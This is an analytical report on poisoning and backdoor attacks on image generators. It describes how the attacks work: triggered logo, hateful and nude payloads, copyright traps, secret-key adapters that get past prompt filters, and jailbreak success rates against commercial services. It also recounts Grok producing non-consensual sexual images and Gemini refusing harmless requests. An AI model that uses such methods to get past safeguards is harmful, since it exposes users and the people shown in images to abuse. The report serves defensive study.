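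With the stock phrase as a trigger, putting the logo in 5% of the training pictures worked as well as putting it in all of them without a trigger. The captions probably explain the difference. Without a trigger, the captions don't distinguish pictures with the logo from those without it, so the model learns only that the logo is fairly common. In these tests, it drew the logo about half as often as the logo occurred in the training set. When the phrase accompanies the logo, the model can link the two closely even from a few examples. Users who type the phrase out of habit then activate the backdoor. The poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues tested were more effective still, producing a logo more than 90% of the time.

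The logo can also spread to other models. In four trials, Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from a poisoned one. From the first model to the second, the share of pictures with the logo fell from 51% to 43%, 48% to 41% and 43% to 35% in three trials, and from 18% to 7% in the fourth. A developer who trains on generated pictures from the web could therefore end up with a model that draws someone else's logo. The effect would probably be much weaker in practice, because those pictures would make up a small part of the training set.

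A more recent attack keeps the logo almost invisible until a user edits the picture with another company's software. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) poisoned the open model FLUX.1 so that it drew very faint logos or shapes into plain backgrounds. A user might then upload a picture with a faint car logo to a commercial editor and ask it to add a car. Although the editor hasn't been changed, it also responds to the logo and may draw a car of that brand.

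The researchers tested six payloads with editors from Google and OpenAI. The poisoned generator put the faint shape into 84% of its pictures, and 48% of all its pictures ended up with the visible payload after a suitable edit. In about a third of the successful cases, volunteers had noticed the shape before the edit. The request also has to suit the payload. In an earlier test, the researchers inserted a car maker's logo themselves, and Google's editor drew the logo in 45% of pictures when asked for a car but in only 3% when asked for a laptop. A user who found the logo would probably blame the editor, although the tampering was in the generator.

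Jang and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure would make people like the brand more. They cite the mere-exposure effect, the psychological finding that people tend to prefer things they have seen before, but didn't test it with generated pictures. Neither team measured brand preference or sales. Users might equally resent an advertisement they never asked for, especially if they had already printed it on a poster.

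### Obscene and hateful pictures

Some payloads would immediately hurt the person who sees them. For *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023; not the team that attacked captioners) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on hateful cartoons from the web forum 4chan, each captioned as a photo of a cat. They then asked the model 100 times for a photo of a cat.

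With 20 training pictures, the generated images closely resembled the intended cartoon for all four cartoons tested. With five, the attack worked in some cases. Average similarity to the original was then 77% for an antisemitic caricature and 53% for a cartoon frog. These figures are similarity scores from an image-recognition model, not attack success rates, so they don't show how many of the images a person would recognise as the intended cartoon.

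Five pictures is far fewer than the 100 or so that Nightshade needs, but here they weren't mixed with clean ones. Wu, Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning and supplies the finished model, either by uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face or by working as a contractor. We can infer little from their result about how many pictures an outsider would need to post on the web.

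The simplest version of the attack was also easy to discover. The model produced the caricature when asked for dogs, and even for trucks and aeroplanes. The general quality of its pictures fell too. Its score on FID, a standard measure of how much a model's pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), rose from 40 to 92. Anyone who tried a few prompts before launching a service would probably have noticed a problem.

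The researchers found that the damage spread most to subjects that the untampered model draws similarly to cats, so they limited it by adding one ordinary picture of a dog to the 20 poisoned ones. The model then drew dogs, trucks and aeroplanes normally but still drew the caricature when asked for a cat, and the FID score fell to 49. The same method made the model draw naked women when asked for a cat.

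Cats are a popular subject, so a backdoor like this would reach many users but probably wouldn't last long. If one prompt in 1,000 on the invented service above asked for a photo of a cat, 10,000 people a day could receive the payload, and the company would learn from their complaints exactly which word to test. An attacker could do more lasting damage by choosing a subject that mainly interests the group under attack. The picture would then reach fewer people, mainly those it insults. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe this possibility but did not test such pairings, to avoid helping anyone misuse them.

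A filter on the service's output might not stop hateful cartoons. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker treats one of the four cartoons as safe. The paper also cites a more specialised classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general but only 44% on hateful memes. Many of these cartoons look harmless to anyone who doesn't know their history, whereas software can easily recognise a naked person.

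The researchers acknowledge that no human viewers took part in the study. Even so, we need less evidence to conclude that this payload would cause harm than we would for a red tie or a logo. Someone who asks for a cat and receives an antisemitic caricature has been insulted, whether or not the image changes their beliefs. The extent of the harm to the service is less certain. The researchers expect users to lose trust in it, but they didn't measure this.

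### Near-copies of protected works

The fourth payload mainly targets the company that trained the model. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a copyright owner who plants a work in a model's training data so they can sue the developer. The paper's attack, SilentBadDiffusion, is designed to work against a developer who tries to keep copyrighted pictures out of the training set.

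The attacker has an AI model list the main parts of the work, usually four or five, and describe each in a short phrase. Other software cuts out each part and paints a new scene around it, and each new picture gets a caption that includes the phrase. None of these pictures looks much like the original. On a similarity scale where researchers treat scores above 0.5 as a likely copy, the closest poisoned picture scored 0.44 on average. During training, the image generator learns to associate each phrase with one part. A prompt that contains all the phrases can then lead it to put the parts back together.

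In the main tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked 20 pictures in each setting. When poison made up 10% of the training set, the trigger prompt produced near-copies 32.9% of the time for Pokémon pictures and 47.6% for pictures from Midjourney. The rate fell quickly as they added clean data. With an average of 118 poisoned pictures, it was 25.2% when the set had 5,000 clean pictures, 4.6% with 30,000, and 1.13% with 60,000, where poison made up 0.2% of the training set.

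A near-copy rate of 1.13% could still be enough for someone planning a lawsuit, who can enter the same prompt 100 times and needs only one near-copy as evidence. It poses very little danger to ordinary users, who would have to describe every main part of a work they had never seen, and would even then have only about a one in 90 chance of getting a near-copy. The few who got one could publish it without knowing that the original existed.

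The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% poison, the rate for the Midjourney pictures rose from 18.1% in version 1.1 to 47.6% in version 1.4, then fell slightly in version 1.5. Wang and colleagues say the rate rose because the later versions are better at combining several things in one picture. That explanation is reasonable, and if it is right, current generators would be more vulnerable, but five closely related versions of an old model are weak evidence for it.

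### Do slanted pictures change people's judgments?

These experiments all measure what a model draws, not whether using a poisoned generator changes anyone's beliefs, purchases or votes. Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on users' beliefs to future work. The closest evidence comes from experiments that showed people slanted pictures that didn't come from a backdoor.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran a randomised survey experiment with AI-generated faces. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. People showed more racial and gender bias after seeing faces with little variety in race and gender, and less after seeing a more inclusive set. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no significant difference, so such labels may not protect viewers.

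This result also suggests that some of the payloads in the bias study could do good. AlDahoul and colleagues found that an untampered Stable Diffusion XL shows professors as men about 90% of the time, so the backdoor that turned most "cinematic" professors into women would be more likely to reduce viewers' gender bias than to increase it. Naseh and colleagues themselves note that their method could make pictures of certain professions more representative. An attacker who wanted to strengthen the stereotype could change little, because the model already produces it nearly every time. A backdoor can change the most when the untampered model's pictures are varied or show the opposite bias to the one the attacker wants.

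Slanted pictures can also affect people who have never used a generator. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated hiring exercise in which 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. Participants who first saw applicants with AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive then rated real candidates less trustworthy and less suitable for the job than participants who had seen ordinary photographs did. They also put fewer real candidates forward for an interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect.

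Alvero and colleagues had people rate faces that 23 image generators made from prompts that didn't mention looks. With no attacker involved, all 23 produced faces that were rated more attractive on average than photographs of real people. If this affects hiring outside the laboratory, it already does so on a far larger scale than a backdoor with a rare trigger could.

Ordinary image searches may have a similar influence. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues in which searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened gender biases in people's beliefs and hiring preferences.

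These experiments make it plausible that a backdoor could influence people, but they probably overstate the effect of a typical one. The participants saw a whole series of slanted faces, while someone who happens to type two trigger words may see one slanted picture among hundreds of normal ones. The effect could be larger if an organisation often illustrates the same subject. A health website that asks the generator for a picture of a doctor reading for every page could show the payload to all its visitors, even if only one employee typed the trigger.

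Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a tampered or a clean generator, giving them an illustration task that includes the trigger, and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards and again some weeks later. They could also record how many people noticed the slant, which would test the assumption that users overlook it.

### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

People also use image generators to make training data for classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. This is useful when real examples are scarce, as with some skin diseases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that a poisoned generator can pass a backdoor on to a classifier trained on its images.

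In one test, the generator drew golf balls correctly but added a faint pattern to each picture. The label "golf ball" was accurate, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. A classifier trained on these pictures learned to associate the pattern with golf balls. An attacker could then add the pattern to a picture of something else, and the classifier would often misclassify it as a golf ball.

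The researchers trained each classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. With small pictures and a generator trained from scratch, the attack succeeded between 63% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the pattern. With larger pictures, the rate was 52% to 67%. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which takes much less compute than training from scratch, the attack at first succeeded only 2.5% of the time because the model tended to smooth away fine patterns. A sturdier pattern and changes to the training objective raised the rate to 46.5%, and a simpler pattern reached 63.7%.

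The classifier's owner would have little reason to suspect anything. The classifiers trained with poisoned data were slightly more accurate on clean pictures than one trained on only real pictures, because the extra examples helped. In the test with small pictures, for example, their accuracy was about 94.2%, compared with 93.8%.

The classifiers in these tests had only ten categories, so the results may not carry over to larger systems. The attacker must also be able to put the pattern into a picture the classifier will process. That would be easy on a website that lets anyone upload pictures, but much harder in a hospital that takes its own pictures.

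## Does a secret trigger help someone who wants to make forbidden images?

Two of the poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues built make sexual or bloody pictures only for someone with a secret key. The key is less useful the more easily its holder could get the same pictures another way.

### What a trigger could offer

Many online image services check each prompt and refuse requests for nudity or gore. A trigger can be a string that means nothing to anyone but the attacker, so a prompt containing it looks harmless. If the service's model has the backdoor, the model generates what the company forbids. In the adapter experiments, the trigger affected the image much as a banned word would, so someone who knew it could presumably combine it with a description of the rest of the picture.

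Someone who has the trigger could also easily pass it on or sell it to people with no technical skill, who would only have to type it. The pictures would come from the company's computers, so the company would probably take the blame. A buyer could claim to have typed a meaningless string by accident.

A secret trigger might also help by disguising what an adapter can do. The sharing platforms don't seem to inspect an adapter's weights, so someone could keep one with a banned capability publicly available on a site.

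Chen and colleagues also expect users to merge the poisoned file into their own models, but calling the result a "distributed generation botnet" seems exaggerated. A botnet's owner can send commands to infected computers, whereas the holder of a key can't reach a merged model on a stranger's hard drive. If the stranger uploaded the model, the key holder could use it, but they already have the original adapter. They would gain something only if the stranger ran the merged model as a public service.

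### Models on one's own computer

A backdoor adds almost nothing for someone who runs an open model at home. They can choose a model that generates sexual images without a secret trigger, and nobody else checks the prompt or the result.

Models made to imitate particular people are also plentiful and easy to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined public listings on Hugging Face and Civitai and identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The people they imitated ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. According to *Researchers*, ASIS International's news report on the study, 96% of the variants targeted identifiable women.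 The download counts don't show how many people used the files or what they made.

These files also provide a particular person's likeness, which a trigger for nudity doesn't. Someone who wants a fake picture of a classmate needs a model that can draw the classmate's face, and a base model has almost certainly never learned it. Even with the trigger, that person would have to train or find a likeness adapter, or use a tool that edits a photograph.

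Even after Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025, people who could exchange adapters and models openly on a forum had little reason to pay for a disguised adapter. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, suggests that at least some users did exchange them this way. Mentions of tools and files on the forum 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025. Sharing may have moved there from Civitai, though the timing doesn't prove it. Three-quarters of the requests for resources on 4chan were for tools that would let people make images independently. The most influential members shared adapters 797 times and whole models 539 times, and users also passed files around through torrents and file-sharing services.

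A disguised adapter might still appeal to someone who fears a search of their computer, or who wants to reach customers on a large site that would soon remove an openly labelled version. In both cases the disguise would help hide what the adapter is for, but it wouldn't change the images.

### Apps that remove clothes

Many people who want such pictures don't run models themselves. "Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and using one usually takes no more skill than uploading the photograph.

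For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), investigators set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two in each company's app store. They searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each, using AI-generated pictures of women. Both stores blocked several of the more explicit terms, but the investigators still found 135 apps that could undress a person in a photo or put them into a pornographic video. Parental controls made little difference, and both stores showed ads for such apps to the boy's accounts.

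The market research firm AppMagic estimates that the 135 apps have had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals greatly overstate the demand for fake nudes because they cover all uses of the apps, some of which also offer ordinary functions such as face swaps. After the investigators contacted the companies, Apple tightened its rules and Google suspended apps, but apps removed from the stores kept working on the test phones.

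Someone who wanted to make money from forbidden pictures could therefore run an app. Selling a trigger looks like a worse business. Any buyer can resell the trigger or post it online, and once the company learns of it, the company can make every copy worthless by adding it to a list of blocked words.

### Strict services without a backdoor

A backdoor could matter more on a large commercial service, where the user can't remove the safeguards. But these services sometimes produce forbidden pictures without a backdoor. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt from the security firm Mindgard drew graphic sexual and violent pictures from both ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, though it contained no explicit request for them. A user who got a picture this way could claim innocence at least as convincingly as someone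 who had typed a secret string. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) counted 1,526 public conversations on X, about 3% of those it analysed, in which a user probably asked Grok for an intimate picture of someone without their consent and got it.

The most careful measurements come from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at White Circle, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, and built a program that searches for prompts that get past a service's safeguards. The program made three pictures from each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one picture broke the rules. For nudity, people confirmed every success. The researchers estimated most of the other figures by taking an AI judge's count and reducing it by the judge's error rate on a sample that people had checked.

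| Forbidden content | DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hateful or dehumanising pictures | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

On the two newer models, nudity was among the hardest kinds of picture to get. The results in the other rows are less certain because human raters often disagreed about what counted as hateful or violent.

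Getting these pictures took many requests. At the success rates for nudity, a user would on average have to request about 23 pictures from DALL·E 3 before a prompt succeeded, and about 92 from GPT-Image-2. The program had also made 2,500 requests to each service beforehand to learn what worked. A company that monitors its users might well close an account long before it made that many. A trigger that worked nine times in ten would save most of this effort, provided that nothing blocked the picture before it reached the user.

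Someone who wants to make forbidden images can also use a less strict service. In the first stage of the search, when the program was still learning, 40.1% of prompts produced confirmed nudity on Leonardo.ai, compared with 1.5% on GPT-Image-2.

Published success rates for such attacks can be unreliable. Kharlapenko and colleagues retested earlier methods, some with reported success rates of around 30%, and found that almost none of the pictures broke the rules by their stricter standard. The older studies had relied on automatic judges that often mistook harmless pictures for explicit ones. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewritten prompts raised the chance of getting unsafe images from DALL·E 3 from zero to over 50%. That is far above the rates in the table, but "unsafe" may not mean the same thing in the two studies.

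OpenAI has since released newer models, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how they handled prompts that the company wrote to provoke forbidden pictures. On one new model, 0.52% of the sexual prompts led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. The rate was 1.04% on the other new model and 2.07% on the previous version. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, so these would be one, two and four pictures. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas White Circle's program kept adapting to each service, so these results don't show how often the new models would fail against it.

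### A check on the finished picture

OpenAI describes checks at several points. One model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and then the generated picture before the user sees it.

A trigger can get a request past the checks on the prompt, but the check on the finished picture is a separate model that the attacker hasn't altered, and it examines the picture itself. A nude that came from a secret string looks the same as any other nude. The user's chance of receiving a forbidden picture is therefore roughly:

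chance per picture = attack success rate × share of such pictures that the check misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trigger works 95% of the time and the check on finished pictures misses 2% of the forbidden pictures it produces. The user then receives a forbidden picture 1.9% of the time, or at least one in about 5.6% of attempts that produce three pictures each. That is within the range that White Circle's program achieved for nudity without any tampering. Without the check, the user would receive a forbidden picture 95% of the time.

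An experiment by Kharlapenko and colleagues shows how much this check can matter. They used an open model, FLUX.2, with a filter that scored each finished picture for sexual content and blocked those above a threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.85, improved versions of two earlier attacks got explicit pictures through in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts. With a strict threshold of 0.05, both rates fell to zero, even when the researchers trained the attacks against the strict filter. In smaller runs at this threshold, the researchers' own program still succeeded with about 2.9% of its prompts. A threshold that low would presumably also block some harmless pictures, so a company may not want to use it.

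The experiment involved no backdoor, so its result doesn't directly apply here. The earlier attacks had to find prompts that made the model draw nudity, and a trigger would make that step easy. Someone who knew the trigger could then vary the rest of the prompt until a picture got past the final check. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures how often that would happen, because they combine pictures blocked at the end with requests stopped earlier.

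The check is also weaker when a picture is forbidden for reasons that aren't obvious from the image. It may miss hateful cartoons, or a compromising but fully clothed scene if it can't tell that the man shown is a local politician. A backdoor that produces such pictures would keep more of its advantage.

### When a backdoor would add something

The most promising target for a misuser would be a service that screens prompts carefully but doesn't check the finished images, and that lets users load adapters from strangers. The misuser could upload a disguised adapter and run it on the service's computers, so they wouldn't need a powerful graphics card at home. It is unclear whether Civitai and Liblib fit this description, because the trials there didn't include the sexual or bloody payloads.

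On a service like OpenAI's, the attacker would first have to get the backdoor into the company's own model, which would probably require an insider's help. An insider with that much access might also be able to exempt an account from the filters, which would make the backdoor unnecessary.

A person who mainly wants to embarrass the company has a different reason to use its service. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark and a signed record of origin in the pictures it generates. Unlike a picture made on a home computer, an obscene picture with these marks would be good evidence that the service had made it. But one such picture is enough for a scandal, and a patient user may be able to get it with ordinary prompts, without a secret trigger. For anyone who wants to pass a fake off as a photograph, the marks are a disadvantage.

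At present, a secret trigger would help a few misusers with unusual needs but add little to the supply of forbidden images. This could change if strict services became much harder to fool and app stores removed nudify apps effectively, because a working trigger would then be scarcer and more valuable. Even then, anyone with a suitable computer could easily use the models that people have already downloaded.

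Direct evidence could also change the judgment. With a platform's permission, researchers could run a secret-key adapter on its online generator with all the usual filters on, and report the share of forbidden pictures that reached the user. A high share would mean that the check on finished pictures is less protective than it seems. Investigators could look for triggers on sale in the forums where people already trade adapters. Services could search their logs for a meaningless string that appears in many accounts' prompts shortly before the output filter blocks a picture.

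## Has a poisoned image generator harmed anyone, or a company's name, so far?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a backdoored image generator harmed a user, a person shown in a picture, or a company. A search of three public records of AI failures and attacks, and of news coverage up to early December 2026, found none. It did find several events that people cite as evidence that these attacks are already happening, and many cases of harm from image generators not known to have been poisoned.

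### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. The entries on image generators that the search found describe people misusing models, with no sign of tampering. The database's *Synthetic image generation technology* page includes an entry on explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, which came from a Telegram group in January 2024 and got more than 45 million views on X before they were removed. The database also lists naked pictures of underage girls in a Spanish town, and an invented soldier whose account steered followers towards paid adult content. An older entry, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, covers people who reportedly got hold of the model before its release.

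The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and uses AI to sort them. In its ratings, "incident" means harm has happened and "hazard" means harm could plausibly happen. *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in the monitor, rates artists' use of Nightshade as a hazard because the main article reported no concrete harm. But the ratings for individual articles are inconsistent. Seven of the entry's articles appear to be copies of one essay or links to it, yet the monitor rated three as hazards, two as incidents, and two as background information.

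A more recent entry, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), does carry the "incident" label. It describes a covert trade in inserting false data and backdoors into large AI models, with harms such as misinformation and misleading product recommendations. It doesn't name an image generator or a particular victim, so it is evidence that people sell data poisoning, but not that anyone has used a backdoored image model.

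The third record is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), MITRE grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS had 33 case studies at that point. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced more than 20 new case studies from a project that strengthened the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents. The search found no backdoored image generator with real victims among the case studies.

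A search like this can support the claim that no case is known, but it can't rule one out, because it could miss a case that someone filed under another name, reported only in a language the search didn't cover, or settled privately.

### Malicious code in model files

Attackers hide malicious code in model files. In February 2024, the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog thought security researchers might have uploaded some of the files, so the number of criminal attacks was probably lower. The files used pickle, a storage format in which hidden instructions can run as soon as someone opens the file with an unsafe loading function.

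The same trick works with adapters. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) used a controlled environment to load two adapter files from a Hugging Face repository. The files ran commands, collected information about the computer, read system files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but the public could still download it when Ali reported it in May 2026. The repository's name suggested it was a test, and Ali doesn't identify anyone who loaded the files and suffered a loss.

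These attacks target the computer and don't change the pictures. The confusion comes partly from vocabulary, since JFrog's headline called its discovery a "silent backdoor", meaning secret access to a machine. The defences also differ. Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, prevents hidden code from running but would still load poisoned weights.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Some of the best-known examples are exercises. MITRE CTID (2024) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in ResNet18, an open model that recognises objects in pictures. In the PoisonGPT exercise, researchers altered a language model to give false information and published it on Hugging Face under a name similar to the original's. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS entries, unwitting users could have downloaded the altered model and might then have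 lost trust in the original model's creators. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed the exercise. PromptRiskDB also includes a case on badly configured stores of software packages, which describes what an adversary "could" do with the models inside them.

Lists of "real" attacks often include research studies. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) presents four prominent real-world cases and concludes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but none of the four involves an image generator with a backdoor. One is a study of how altered medical data could mislead a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Another concerns Wikipedia and LAION, and seems to be the work in which Carlini and colleagues calculated what an attacker could have bought. The other two are a Russian-linked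 network that spreads manipulated articles, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November 2026, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run hostile code. Microsoft files the report under research, and its summary describes what such files "can trigger" without naming a victim. This suggests that the company's researchers built the attacks themselves, though they may have found them in use. Either way, the targets were coding agents, so the report isn't evidence of an attack on an image generator.

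The trials on Civitai and Liblib come closest to a real attack on people who use image generators, but Chen and colleagues kept their adapters private.

### Why is there no known case?

Attacks may be rare, they may go unnoticed, or attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. A simple calculation helps to show how much we can infer from the empty record:

expected published cases = attacks × share noticed × share of those traced to a backdoor × share of those made public

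Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers have released 100 poisoned models and adapters. Users notice something wrong with 30% of them, someone traces 10% of those to a backdoor, and half of those discoveries become public. We would then expect 1.5 published cases, with about a 22% chance of seeing none. With 1,000 attacks we would expect 15, and seeing none would be very surprising. But if the payload were subtle enough that users noticed only 1% of the attacks, we would expect only 0.5 published cases from 1,000 attacks.

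The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that there has been no large wave of crude attacks. People who share adapters discuss them constantly, so if a popular file kept putting a phishing link or a racist caricature in pictures, someone would probably have complained publicly. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against slanted pictures, which most users would put down to chance, and against attacks triggered by a secret key, which only the key's owner would type.

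The tracing step is probably the weakest. Ali found the hostile adapter files through automatic scanning, and such scanners are common because security companies have looked for malicious code for decades. Checks of an adapter's weights for hidden behaviour seem to be much rarer. If investigators look only for malicious code, the records will contain only that kind of attack, even if attackers are also hiding behaviour in weights.

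But attackers also have good reasons to choose other methods. Anyone who wants forbidden pictures can use an open model or a nudify app. The OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) describes a nudify app's publicly exposed database, which contained explicit fakes of real people and pictures of celebrities as children. A thief who can persuade strangers to load a file will usually gain more from code that steals passwords than from a link inside a picture, because someone still has to read the link and type it in.

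There are easier ways to commit misuse and theft than poisoning an image generator. That is enough to explain the lack of known cases, and it makes such attacks likely to be rare. The explanation is weaker for hidden advertising or political slant, where a backdoor has the advantage of being hard to trace. Some attacks of that kind could already exist undetected.

### Tay

Without a real case, similar failures with other causes are the best guide to how a poisoned image generator could harm a company. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter. Users deliberately fed it racist and abusive messages, and Tay soon produced similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

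Tay is the closest of the three comparisons to a poisoning attack, because outsiders deliberately tried to corrupt what the system produced. Hershkovitz uses it to show how quickly users can redirect a model's behaviour. But Tay had no secret trigger, and anyone could see what was happening.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of the users, but it also apologised and took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Much of the public criticism was that the company should have expected people on the internet to behave like this. The direct harm was the loss of Tay, which Microsoft withdrew for good after a brief return a week later also went wrong. The worst was over within days, but security writers were still using Tay as a standard example ten years later.

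### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War and as America's founding fathers, without any outside interference. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where that made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

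Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. The company took nearly all the blame, and many critics accused it of political bias. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results completely unacceptable. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4% the following Monday, reducing its market value by tens of billions of dollars. The fall may have had other causes too, and the shares recovered within about a month. Google began to restore pictures of people in late August, about six months after stopping them, first for some paying customers.

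These pictures resemble the slanted payloads in Naseh and colleagues' experiments, because the model filled in a detail that the prompt hadn't specified. The public noticed within weeks because many of the pictures contradicted well-known history. The same kind of slant in the skin colour of doctors could last much longer, because those pictures wouldn't contradict any known fact. The reaction also suggests that a company could be accused of political bias over pictures that an attacker had caused, at least until it could explain them.

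### Grok

The Grok affair was far larger and has lasted much longer. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them or put them in a sexual pose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexual images over 11 days, according to AI CERTs, a training company. About 23,000 of them probably showed minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls 23,000 the minimum number of child abuse images, a stronger claim than AI CERTs' wording supports.

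No evidence suggests that an outsider planted the behaviour, and there is little doubt that Grok did what users openly asked it to do. Vergnolle argues that xAI, which develops Grok, removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Her account of xAI's motive is an opinion, based partly on allegations that courts haven't tested.

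X tried to put the responsibility on those users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user over such material in July, while facing lawsuits about it itself. It also notes that Elon Musk, who owns the company, had at one point promoted the trend.

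Regulators and victims mostly blamed the companies. The influencer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that X users were turning pictures from her profile into sexual images, and she sued xAI. A separate complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), alleges that the company knew the danger and chose to profit from it.

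X also lost some institutional users over the affair, as the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) records. According to AI CERTs, xAI restricted image access to verified paying accounts. The company had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there is no share-price reaction to compare with Google's. The attention may have had some commercial value. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

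The problem continued long after the first news reports. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

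### Where the Grok proceedings stand

Nearly a year after the affair began, the main British and European investigations have not produced a decision. Britain's media regulator opened its case against X on 12 January 2026. By 3 February, it had concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The regulator also announced an audit that month in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts.

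Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, as of 14 October, the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children. It did so after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The regulator was still gathering evidence, had not issued a provisional notice (the step before a final decision), and promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

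Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

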